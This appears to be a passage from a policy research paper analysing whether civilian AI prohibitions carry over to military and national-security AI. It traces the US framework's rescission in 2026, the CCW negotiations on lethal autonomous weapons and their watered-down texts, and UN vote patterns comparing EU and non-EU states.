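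Several of the prohibitions barely restricted the agencies, however. The rule against "unlawfully" suppressing speech only repeated existing law. The rule on emotions exempted agencies that had a lawful and justified reason, and the casualty rule permitted the practice once the testing and oversight were in place. The framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive. The ban on automating nuclear decisions was firmer, but it probably restricted the armed forces little, because few commanders would want a machine to make that decision.

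The framework also extended some civilian rules to the security sector. Besides the prohibitions, it listed "high-impact" uses of AI, which agencies could adopt only after steps such as a risk assessment and realistic testing. Part of that list came from Memorandum M-24-10, the White House budget office's AI rules for ordinary government agencies. The framework applied the memorandum's categories to security agencies when the activity took place in the United States, affected Americans or related to immigration.

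Officials reused a civilian rule here, which is the mechanism the transfer claim depends on. But the rule they reused contained precautions and no ban, and they mostly limited it to people at home. The precautions largely did not apply to foreign operations, where military competition takes place. The United States also adopted them alone and could reverse them.

Nineteen months later, on 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum behind the framework, together with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was guidance issued under the Biden memorandum, so its list of prohibited uses appears to have been rescinded too.

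Some of its content remains in general terms. The new memorandum forbids security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It contains nothing on inferring emotions or on nuclear decisions.

Readers of the memorandum disagree about how much changed. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum has no framework of concrete protections to replace the old one. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" because both administrations held commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*,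 even reads the administration's June directives as a turn towards caution after a period of giving technology firms a fairly free hand.

Horowitz is right about accountability, but EPIC has the better case on prohibitions. Holding a commander accountable for using a system is different from forbidding its use. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, identifies the remaining difficulty, which is that a line against unlawful surveillance exists but nobody has settled who has the authority to draw it.

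New rules may still come. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems. They were to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which would again make civilian rules a model for security. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no policy appears to be public. Part of the new guidance may never be published, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

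Congress may restore one of the prohibitions in a stronger form, as a statute that a president could not cancel with a memorandum. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Democrats drafted the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. But Liang describes the bill's path as uncertain, and the House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

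| Instrument | Prohibition | Exclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Eight practices, and two more since December 2026 | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | First bans applied in February 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | No specific use; parties must consider whether bans are needed | National defence; parties may also leave out national security | Opened for signature in September 2024 |
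| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | A call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | The military domain | Adopted, not binding |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None on particular uses | AI only for defence or national security | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam's AI law | Some harmful conduct, such as serious manipulation | AI only for defence and security | Passed in December 2025 |
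| US national security framework | Nine uses inside security agencies | Autonomous weapons, left to a Pentagon directive | Withdrawn in June 2026 |

### Whether anyone offered the norm to security

Europe's civilian AI prohibitions mostly do not apply to armed forces. The Commission left military AI out of its first draft of the AI Act, and the Council of Europe had no power over defence. This fits the exclusion explanation.

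Officials who draft a law usually know what governments will refuse, and they may leave it out to save time. The Commission could have omitted the military because it expected governments to refuse. In that case the norm did meet resistance from security interests, but before the drafts were published. The published drafts can't rule this out, so the lack of a proposed military ban is weaker evidence for the exclusion explanation than it appears.

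Intelligence services, by contrast, were excluded because the governments insisted on it. The Commission's draft had covered them, and the Parliament wanted to keep them covered. The governments knew what the bans were and approved of them for others, but exempted their own services. That supports the irrelevance explanation, at least for intelligence work.

Even so, a government can agree with a rule and object only to who makes it. France or Poland might refuse to let the EU supervise its intelligence services, yet ban the practices listed in Article 5 under national law. If member states were now writing those bans into their own intelligence laws, the exclusion would look like a dispute about sovereignty. If they leave their services free to do what companies may not, it will look much more like a judgement that the norm does not apply to security.

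The exclusions may also have been necessary to get any bans passed. Governments worried about restrictions on their armies and intelligence services could have held up the AI Act, and a guarantee that it would not touch them made it easier to accept. A legislator who wants a civilian ban quickly has a good reason to offer the same guarantee. Each law that does so gives the next government a precedent for exempting security as well as for banning something. This would be a problem for the transfer claim, because passing more civilian bans could also make the exemption seem more normal.

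The EU AI Act excludes military AI, which Recital 24 leaves to public international law. For autonomous weapons, that has mainly meant the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any government can veto a new rule.

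## The negotiating record: what the drafts lost and what was agreed in November 2026

In July 2026 the expert group's draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, the same words civilian AI regulators use. The report the group adopted in September contained none of the four.

States removed civilian standards from a text about weapons, which may be evidence against the transfer claim. It is hard to be sure, because the delegates who wanted the words out gave legal reasons and the final cuts took place in private.

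### How the text changed

Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, revised the rolling text as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a useful baseline because the group had provisionally agreed on its wording. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) In den Bosch issued a new version on 5 June 2026, put it into a draft report on 7 July and circulated further suggestions on 11 August. He revised the draft again on 3 September, with a day and a half of the last session left.

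The best public evidence of who wanted which change is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts that speech-recognition software made from recordings of that session. The transcripts are not official records and contain small errors. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, published a short account of what the adopted report kept and lost.

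| Provision | In December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization of the weapons | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in | Kept, with new wording |
| Human judgement and control | Needed to keep the weapons' use within the law | Kept, with new wording |
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | A ban on using them | Kept |
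| Making, stockpiling or transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" from it | The chair removed it on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account from the design stage | Gone from the adopted report |
| Law beyond humanitarian law | International law in general | Narrowed in the adopted report |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" for them | Gone from the adopted report |
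| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of the four | All four in the July draft, none in the adopted report |
| Bias | States should prevent and mitigate it | Still in the draft on 3 September; not among the losses Human Rights Watch lists |
| Limits on targets | Use only against "military objects" | Gone by July |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban in the July draft; the Red Cross proposed one in August |

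### The parts that survived

A ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law adds little, because an army that used such a weapon would already be breaking the law.

Russia still objected to the wording of the ban, which in the December text began "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use". On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate proposed that the weapons "must not be used" instead, and called this a matter of style. India's delegate sympathised. Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Cuba, Panama and Peru wanted to keep the word "prohibited" because they favour a two-tier instrument that bans some weapons and regulates the rest. On 4 September, according to that day's transcript, Türkiye's delegate listed this paragraph among those that used "must", so Russia seems to have got its wording.

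The requirement for human control also changed. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that at the March session the United States refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations objected. Human Rights Watch says the final report affirms control and judgement, but a speaker from Nottingham University pointed out on 3 September that two paragraphs of the draft no longer had "human" before "control". On the last day Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", and In den Bosch used the same phrase when he presented the report a week later. In that phrase, "human" describes the judgement but not necessarily the control, so a government could argue that an automatic safeguard counts as control.

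The revised draft of 3 September also added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on exercising human judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that an army in heavy fighting could then decide that supervising its weapons was not feasible.

The characterization of the weapons became broader in one respect. The June version, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), covered "functionally integrated technological components". The adopted version covers components "operating together". Aurel Sari's example on EJIL: Talk! is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would have fallen outside the June wording. It might fall inside the new wording, although In den Bosch told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing.

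He also put on record how the group understood an exception. The exception seems to exclude from the characterization a weapon that soldiers send against a specific group of targets they have picked, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects its own targets from a whole class, such as any tank it finds, still fits the characterization.

### Four words from civilian regulation

The words "predictability", "traceability", "reliability" and "explainability" disappeared from the drafts twice. The December text omitted all four, and in January some observers complained that it lacked previously agreed language on the first three, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. All four words were back by July.

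On the morning of 3 September, In den Bosch's revised draft left out "explainable" and kept the other three words. That afternoon the United States asked the group to delete the whole subparagraph, and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep it. In den Bosch put the subparagraph aside for later talks, and the adopted report contains none of the four words. Comparing only the December and September texts would not reveal this loss.

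The speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining traceability as recording what went into a system and what it did, so that people can reconstruct events. Reliability would be the probability that the system functions correctly. Predictability would mean being able to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions, and explainability would mean being able to understand that behaviour.

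According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, Pakistan's delegate explained why an army would need all four. An officer has to judge before an attack whether the weapon will stay within the law, which is possible only if it behaves predictably and consistently. If something goes wrong, investigators have to find out who was responsible, which requires records they can understand.

These ideas are common in civilian rules. The Nottingham speaker told delegates that the terms already appear in binding instruments on AI and robotics. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to build automatic logging into "high-risk" civilian systems so that people can trace what the systems did.

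But the AI Act imposes that duty on systems it allows, so the four lost words come from civilian regulation, while the transfer claim is about civilian prohibitions. The December text does not mention the practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. The loss of the four words shows that some states resisted a civilian standard of good engineering, but it is much weaker evidence about whether having banned one kind of AI makes a state readier to ban another.

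The words also have a separate history in the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, connects them with the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Soldiers cannot direct a weapon at a military target if they do not know what it will do. A delegate could defend predictability on that ground without thinking about civilian AI. Pakistan, which made the fullest case for the four words, is not bound by the European bans.

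Some people did try to bring civilian law into the discussion. UNODA's page for the session lists a lunchtime event on 1 September, organised by a group called PEACEMOMO and offices of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The event compared the AI Act with South Korea's AI law to see how human judgement and control could work in practice. But on 3 September, the governments that defended the four words argued from humanitarian law and accountability, and it was the university speaker who brought up civilian regulation. This fits the exclusion explanation, under which governments would not propose applying civilian rules to weapons.

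### Were the words too vague?

The delegates who objected to the four words did not reject the idea that a weapon should work properly. Russia's delegate said nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how armies would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates supported "an appropriate level" of predictability and reliability but noted that the group had not agreed on definitions. Israel's delegate worried mostly about "traceable".

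Türkiye's objection was more technical. Its delegate argued that no complex system is perfectly predictable, least of all one that learns, and that the text should therefore require only that weapons be "adequately" predictable. Türkiye said that Norway, France and Singapore had made similar proposals in private.

The United States went further. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law contains no general duty to understand a weapon, only duties about how to attack. The delegation was willing to mention testing and "reliability" if the text tied them to those duties, but it wanted the rest of the subparagraph deleted.

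A rule that a weapon must be "predictable" is not much use until someone decides how predictable, and in what conditions. In civilian regulation, technical standards and court cases can settle such questions later. The CCW has no regulator or court to do that for armies, so states could dispute a vague word indefinitely.

Still, vagueness does not fully explain the deletion. Definitions for all four words were on offer. Pakistan had said it was open to qualifiers such as "adequately", and Austria and Ireland were willing to consider other wording. A delegation concerned only with clarity could have taken up one of these offers.

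The deadline may have mattered too. Panama's delegate reminded the room on Thursday afternoon that about 25 hours remained, and deleting a disputed phrase is quicker than defining it. The next two years should help to show whether clarity was the problem. If it was, the United States and Russia should accept the four words once someone has defined them properly.

### Design, manufacture and sale

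Under a clause in the December text, states "must" take the agreed rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons. By August, "must" had become "should". Russia wanted to delete the clause as redundant. The United States also wanted it deleted, because it found the clause unclear about what states had to do and thought "should" weakened duties that were already binding.

Brazil's delegate answered that design was the most critical phase, because decisions made then determine whether an army can follow the rules later. Pakistan's delegate added that if the clause was redundant, keeping it would do no harm. They lost, and according to Human Rights Watch the adopted report does not refer to design or development.

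Russia did accept some mentions of design, however. In the same meeting, its delegate proposed adding a passage, taken from the group's 2019 report, on the risks to consider during "design, development, testing, and deployment", including loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. South Korea suggested using that passage in place of the disputed clause. Russia apparently accepted that designers should consider risk, but did not want the new text to specify which rules they should design for.

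The ban on making the weapons disappeared more openly. The December draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any of these weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. On 2 September Türkiye asked the group to delete this ban. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law governs how armies use weapons, and that bans on production come from special treaties such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions.

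In den Bosch removed the paragraph the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript for that session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Germany, Ireland, Austria, Belgium and Brazil were among the states that regretted the decision. Germany's ambassador said for the record that production and transfer would remain part of any future negotiation.

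This deletion matters more for the comparison with civilian prohibitions than the loss of the four words does. The AI Act bans both the sale and the use of prohibited systems, and a frontier capability ban would have to apply even earlier, to development. The deleted paragraph on manufacture was the part of the weapons draft most like these bans. Without it, the text limits how armies use a weapon but does not restrict the companies that build and export it.

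### Ethics and human rights

The December text required human judgement and control to comply with "international law, in particular IHL [international humanitarian law]", and called for "due regard for ethical considerations". Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version cuts the reference to ethics and covers only humanitarian law. In den Bosch described the scope a little more widely, as "international law applicable in armed conflict".

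On either description, human rights law has lost ground. Europe's civilian AI bans rest largely on fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Someone arguing from those bans to a ban on autonomous weapons would probably start from rights or ethics, for example by saying that a machine should not sort people into categories and treat them accordingly. The adopted text contains less language to support such an argument.

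It's harder to say who was responsible for these cuts. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording. The American delegate had complained on 2 September that some paragraphs went beyond the scope of the CCW. That is a real legal argument, and a delegate could make it without having any view on ethics.

### Weapons that target people

Campaigners have long wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, as opposed to tanks or radars. The December text did not include one, so its absence from the September text was not a change.

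In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding a paragraph that would prohibit states from developing or using an autonomous weapon that a person sets off by being present, coming near or touching it, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also feared that police forces would start to use these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

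The ICRC's other proposal was to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships, whose status doesn't depend on how they are being used at the time. Other objects can become lawful targets temporarily. A civilian bus becomes a target when an army uses it to carry soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives.

Earlier drafts had included this limit. The December text restricted the weapons' targets to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as the same rule. The limit was missing from the July draft, which reused the text of 5 June, so someone must have removed it in the first five months of the year. The group held a formal session in March, when In den Bosch rewrote that part of the text, and two evenings of talks that campaigners could not attend. The drafts do not show which government wanted the limit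 removed.

The changes In den Bosch announced on 3 September included neither of the ICRC's proposals. By then Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, was asking for a ban on anti-personnel systems at the next stage of the talks.

### Bias lasted longer

The weapons drafts, like civilian AI rules, also addressed bias. The December text called on states to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". A separate line covered automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

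The United States objected on 2 September that these paragraphs had no connection with humanitarian law. It proposed that they cover only bias that makes a weapon more likely to attack civilians or civilian objects. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, argued that racism, sexism and ableism in AI systems were a reason for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Türkiye, which opposed much of the rest of the text, had no difficulty with the bias paragraphs because they used "should" and called only for what was possible. The next day Britain, Switzerland and Belgium complained that the words "as feasible" weakened the paragraphs. The American delegate was willing to drop those words, provided "as far as possible" did not replace them, and In den Bosch removed "as feasible" immediately.

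The wording on bias was still in the text a day before the group adopted it, and in one respect had become firmer. If it stayed in, it is the clearest case of the agreed report including a standard also found in civilian AI rules. It was probably easier to accept than a ban on manufacture because it was only a recommendation, and because commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons that misidentify targets.

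### What the private talks hide

The public transcripts show which delegations asked for deletions, but not how the group finally agreed to them. In den Bosch moved the hardest paragraphs into evening sessions without observers present. On Friday 4 September he held a short formal meeting (the public recording lasts nine minutes), stopped the clock and sent the parties to another room to finish. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, though its official date is the 4th.

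Some of the bargaining was hidden even in filmed sessions. The December text said that humanitarian law applied "regardless of the technology used". When Russia asked why this phrase was gone, In den Bosch replied that "another delegation" had wanted the change. The American delegate then explained that some rules do depend on the technology, since the CCW has separate protocols for mines and incendiary weapons. Russia wanted the broader wording back, so the two governments were not acting as a bloc, at least on this point.

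Campaigners also had a reason to be careful about naming governments. On 31 August Russia accepted the observer arrangements for that session only, and warned that they would lapse if non-governmental groups politicised the work or accused any state. Three days later Stop Killer Robots said, without naming anyone, that it imagined "some" wanted to turn the measures on human control into an optional menu.

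The public record supports the veto explanation. A few delegations, mostly the United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye, attacked wording that many others defended. A week later, Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But other governments may have pressed for the same cuts in private, or kept quiet because the United States and Russia were already pressing for them.

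On the whole, governments with civilian bans did not weaken the text as readily as others, contrary to what the irrelevance explanation predicts. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, all subject to the AI Act, were among the firmest defenders of the disputed wording. If Türkiye's account is right, France did favour weakening the text slightly, by supporting a softer form of "predictable". But Pakistan, Brazil, Mexico and Cuba, which are not subject to the Act, defended the text just as firmly, so Austria's position is hard to attribute to the European bans.

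The European governments also accepted the losses. Germany's ambassador deeply regretted the deletion on manufacture but said his delegation could still join the consensus. Governments that wanted a stronger text had a veto, like every other government, but using it would have left the group with no report, which would have hurt them more than it hurt the opponents of a treaty. The consensus rule therefore tended to weaken the text, however many delegations preferred stronger wording.

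### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The September report left the group's future work to the review conference, recommending that it endorse the agreed elements and decide the next step by consensus. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia's delegate wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions".

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in 2027 and fifteen in 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to move faster, asking for twenty-five days and a finished draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

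The conference opened on Monday 16 November in disarray, because Russia blocked the agenda. Procedure had disrupted the CCW before. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 shrank from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records. This time the delegates had a week, and they spent much of it behind closed doors. Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

| When | What the text proposed |
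|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
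| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

A clear majority had backed Schialer's proposal earlier in the week. When the United States and Russia resisted, its supporters first compromised on its legal form. By two in the morning the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia still would not accept it. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

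Russia also reportedly objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which nearly repeats the title of the treaty the delegates were meeting under, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia is a party to that treaty but would not commit in advance to further prohibitions or restrictions.

Any party can object again if a later CCW meeting tries to adopt the finished instrument as a "binding protocol". But the mandate requires an instrument by 2028, which is more than Russia had asked for in September. The alternative wording that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", was in the group's previous mandate (United Nations, 2025). If the parties had chosen it, the group would have had its old task again with a new deadline.

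How much the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters will depend on what happens over the next two years. Diplomats can draft the same text under either verb. But a government that agrees to negotiate a protocol accepts that there should be one, and would have to explain itself if it later refused. If it has only agreed to elaborate an instrument, it can work on the text until 2028 and then say that it never wanted more than guidelines.

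### Is "stalled" fair?

In den Bosch called the September report "a monumental result". Britain's delegate called it a significant milestone, and Sari called it a "significant diplomatic breakthrough" despite his doubts about the wording. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was positive but more guarded about the November outcome.

Campaigners saw the November decision very differently. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said delay was putting civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the decision a "damp squib". Løvold, linking to a Washington Post report of 26 September, saw "death by a thousand paper cuts" in both the September and November texts.

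The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In den Bosch had a mandate to produce a set of elements by consensus, and he did so in thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In 2022 the group was still divided over whether to have any new measure, and it now has a list of provisions to work from. Even Human Rights Watch, which thought the report "significantly watered down", considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

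The campaigners judge the talks by the legal obligations they produce, and on that measure the talks have made little progress. The parties have still not settled the question of legal form, which they put off in 2023. Some parties that joined the September consensus do not want it to lead to a treaty. Türkiye accepted the report but stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

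The talks have therefore stalled in producing law, although the drafting has progressed. The group reached agreement on the text partly by removing whatever its members disagreed about. Belgium's delegation had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

Russia and the United States could have ended the process in November by refusing any mandate, but they agreed to one after a night of arguing over its verbs. Perhaps an outright refusal would have been embarrassing when so many governments wanted a treaty, in which case the norm was having some effect on both countries. A less flattering possibility is that the mandate helps Russia keep the issue in the CCW, the one forum where it has a veto. Russia's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, and some of the treaty's supporters may stay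 in the CCW as long as it has a mandate.

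## Votes and stated positions: whether states with civilian AI bans support a weapons treaty

The CCW decides by consensus, so one government's objection can hide how many others share that objection. The UN General Assembly decides by majority and publishes how each government voted.

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee asked the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for autonomous weapons. All UN members vote on disarmament in this committee before the full Assembly does. According to Løvold, 163 states voted for the resolution, five voted against and nine abstained. Three weeks later the CCW's parties dropped the word "negotiate" from their own decision.

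If civilian AI bans made governments readier to restrict weapons, members of the European Union should stand out in these votes. They hardly do.

### Four years of votes

The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
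| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The totals for the first two votes come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The United Nations published a full roll call for 2025, which lists the abstainers as Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

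The full Assembly votes after the committee, usually with a similar result. It passed the 2024 resolution with 166 votes in favour, according to the United Nations. It passed the 2025 resolution on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (United Nations, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). No count for 2026 appears to be public yet.

Support stayed between 91 and 92 percent of the states voting in all four votes. The number of states in favor fell in 2025 and then recovered, mostly because eight fewer states voted in the committee that year than in 2024 or 2026. The first European AI bans took effect in February 2025, between the second vote and the third, and the share in favor barely changed.

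The texts became more demanding over the same period. In 2023 the General Assembly expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General for a report. In 2024 it set up informal consultations in New York. In its 2025 resolution, it asked the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". By 2026 the committee wanted them to move to negotiations. Support held up as the request grew, even though the United States left the majority.

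None of this is a vote for a binding treaty. Løvold writes of a "pro-treaty majority", but the passage he quotes from the 2026 resolution calls for "an instrument", the same noncommittal word that the CCW's parties have used since 2023. A government that wants voluntary guidelines could consistently vote for that.

India's record shows that a state can vote for a resolution without clearly supporting treaty negotiations. It voted against the 2023 resolution and for the 2025 one, an apparent shift in the treaty's favour, but abstained in 2025 on the paragraph about future negotiations. In September 2026, at the meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference, its delegate asked for a mandate to "continue deliberations" and enough time to do so.

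### Why the United States changed sides

The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025 and 2026. This is the most important change in the four years, because the United States also has a veto in the CCW.

The earlier yes votes showed less support for a treaty than they seemed to. *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) reports that the 2024 resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed doing so. The United States therefore voted for a text it had helped keep weak.

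By November 2025, the resolution had added a mention of negotiations, and Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as president. The roll call gives some support to both changes as explanations for the American vote. The committee voted on several paragraphs separately, and the American delegation accepted some of them but voted against the one on future negotiations, which suggests that it objected to the new wording.

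But the United States also voted against many other resolutions that autumn. It cast the only vote against those on the nuclear test-ban treaty, the Arms Trade Treaty, the link between disarmament and development, and respect for environmental norms in arms control agreements. None of these has much to do with AI, so the American change on autonomous weapons was probably part of a broader turn against UN disarmament texts, and the United States might have opposed a milder resolution too.

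Domestic limits on AI did not prevent the United States from becoming less willing to discuss international prohibitions. When it voted no in November 2025, the 2024 framework that prohibited certain uses of AI inside its security agencies was still formally in force. Trump withdrew it seven months later. A different administration had written the framework, so we can infer little about what Trump's officials believed from the fact that it was still in force.

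### Comparing EU members with everyone else

The AI Act's bans apply in all 27 EU countries, so they are the obvious group to compare with the rest of the world. The 2025 vote is the best one to use because the roll call names every state. Two of the votes on individual paragraphs are also harder tests than the vote on the whole resolution. One was on paragraph 3, which mentions future negotiations, and the other was on a preamble paragraph that refers to a legally binding instrument.

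| Vote in the First Committee, November 2025 | EU members in favour | Other states in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 26 of 27 (96%) | 130 of 142 (92%) |
| Paragraph 3, on future negotiations | 24 of 27 (89%) | 111 of 126 (88%) |
| Preamble, on a binding instrument | 23 of 27 (85%) | 112 of 125 (90%) |

EU members were slightly more likely than other states to support the whole resolution and slightly less likely to support the reference to binding law. On negotiations there was no real difference. (I have counted only states that voted yes, no or abstained. The totals differ because some delegations skipped the votes on paragraphs.)

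The 2026 vote probably followed much the same pattern. None of the five states that voted no is in the EU. If all 27 EU members voted yes, so did 136 of the other 150 voters, or 91 percent. If Poland abstained again, the yes share would be 96 percent among EU members and still 91 percent among the rest.

So a civilian ban predicts almost nothing about how a state votes on autonomous weapons, though this doesn't show that the bans have no effect. When nearly nine in ten of the other states already support a paragraph, the EU can't do much better. It could have led by ten percentage points on paragraph 3 only if all 27 members had voted yes. A small effect could easily go undetected in these votes, though a large one would be harder to miss.

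"Other states" is also a very mixed group. It includes the United States and Russia, but also many countries with small armies and no prospect of building such weapons. A fairer comparison is between military allies. Of NATO's 32 members, 23 are in the EU and nine are not:

| Vote in November 2025 | NATO members in the EU | NATO members outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 22 of 23 | 7 of 9 |
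| Paragraph 3, on future negotiations | 20 of 23 | 7 of 9 |
| Preamble, on a binding instrument | 19 of 23 | 7 of 9 |

A larger share of EU members than of non-EU allies voted yes on all three votes, which slightly supports the transfer claim. But the only non-EU allies that didn't vote yes were the United States and Türkiye, each time. If Türkiye had voted yes, the non-EU allies would have had the larger share on both paragraphs. The two groups also aren't fully separate, because Norway and Iceland adopt much of the EU's market law, and Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia are trying to join the EU. Canada and Britain, which have no such tie, voted yes every time.

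The abstentions inside the EU are more informative than the averages. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on both paragraphs, and Poland abstained on the preamble and on the resolution as a whole. All four are on the EU's eastern edge, close to Russia's war in Ukraine. Outside the EU, Japan and South Korea also abstained on both paragraphs, and both have North Korea and China as neighbours. Ukraine, which perhaps has the most direct interest in the subject, did not vote on the resolution.

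These governments have very different civilian AI laws, but they all have a dangerous neighbour. Finland and Estonia are exceptions to the pattern, since they border Russia and still voted in favour every time. Even so, a government's sense of threat seems to explain the hesitation better than its AI laws do, as one would expect if the irrelevance explanation were correct.

Comparing the same state before and after it passes a ban would be a stronger test. Vietnam is the closest case. It voted for the resolution and both paragraphs in November 2025, a month before it passed an AI law with some prohibitions. Vietnam now bans some civilian AI and supports negotiations, but the law can't have caused the earlier vote.

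The same is true of the majority as a whole. The AI Act was not yet law when 152 states voted for the first resolution in December 2023.

### Counting the states that want to negotiate

Voting for a resolution is easier than telling other delegations in Geneva that it is time to negotiate, and by campaigners' count, far fewer states have done the second.

*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains how the total grew. It comes from Automated Decision Research, the team that monitors government positions for Stop Killer Robots. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Other statements brought the number to 46 by the end of the year. The team added 26 countries after the expert group's session in March 2026 and another four in September, when Brazil delivered an updated statement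 for 47. That makes 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

Seventy is a majority of the treaty's 128 parties, but fewer than the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority if every party voted. Some of the governments that have not stated a position might well vote yes.

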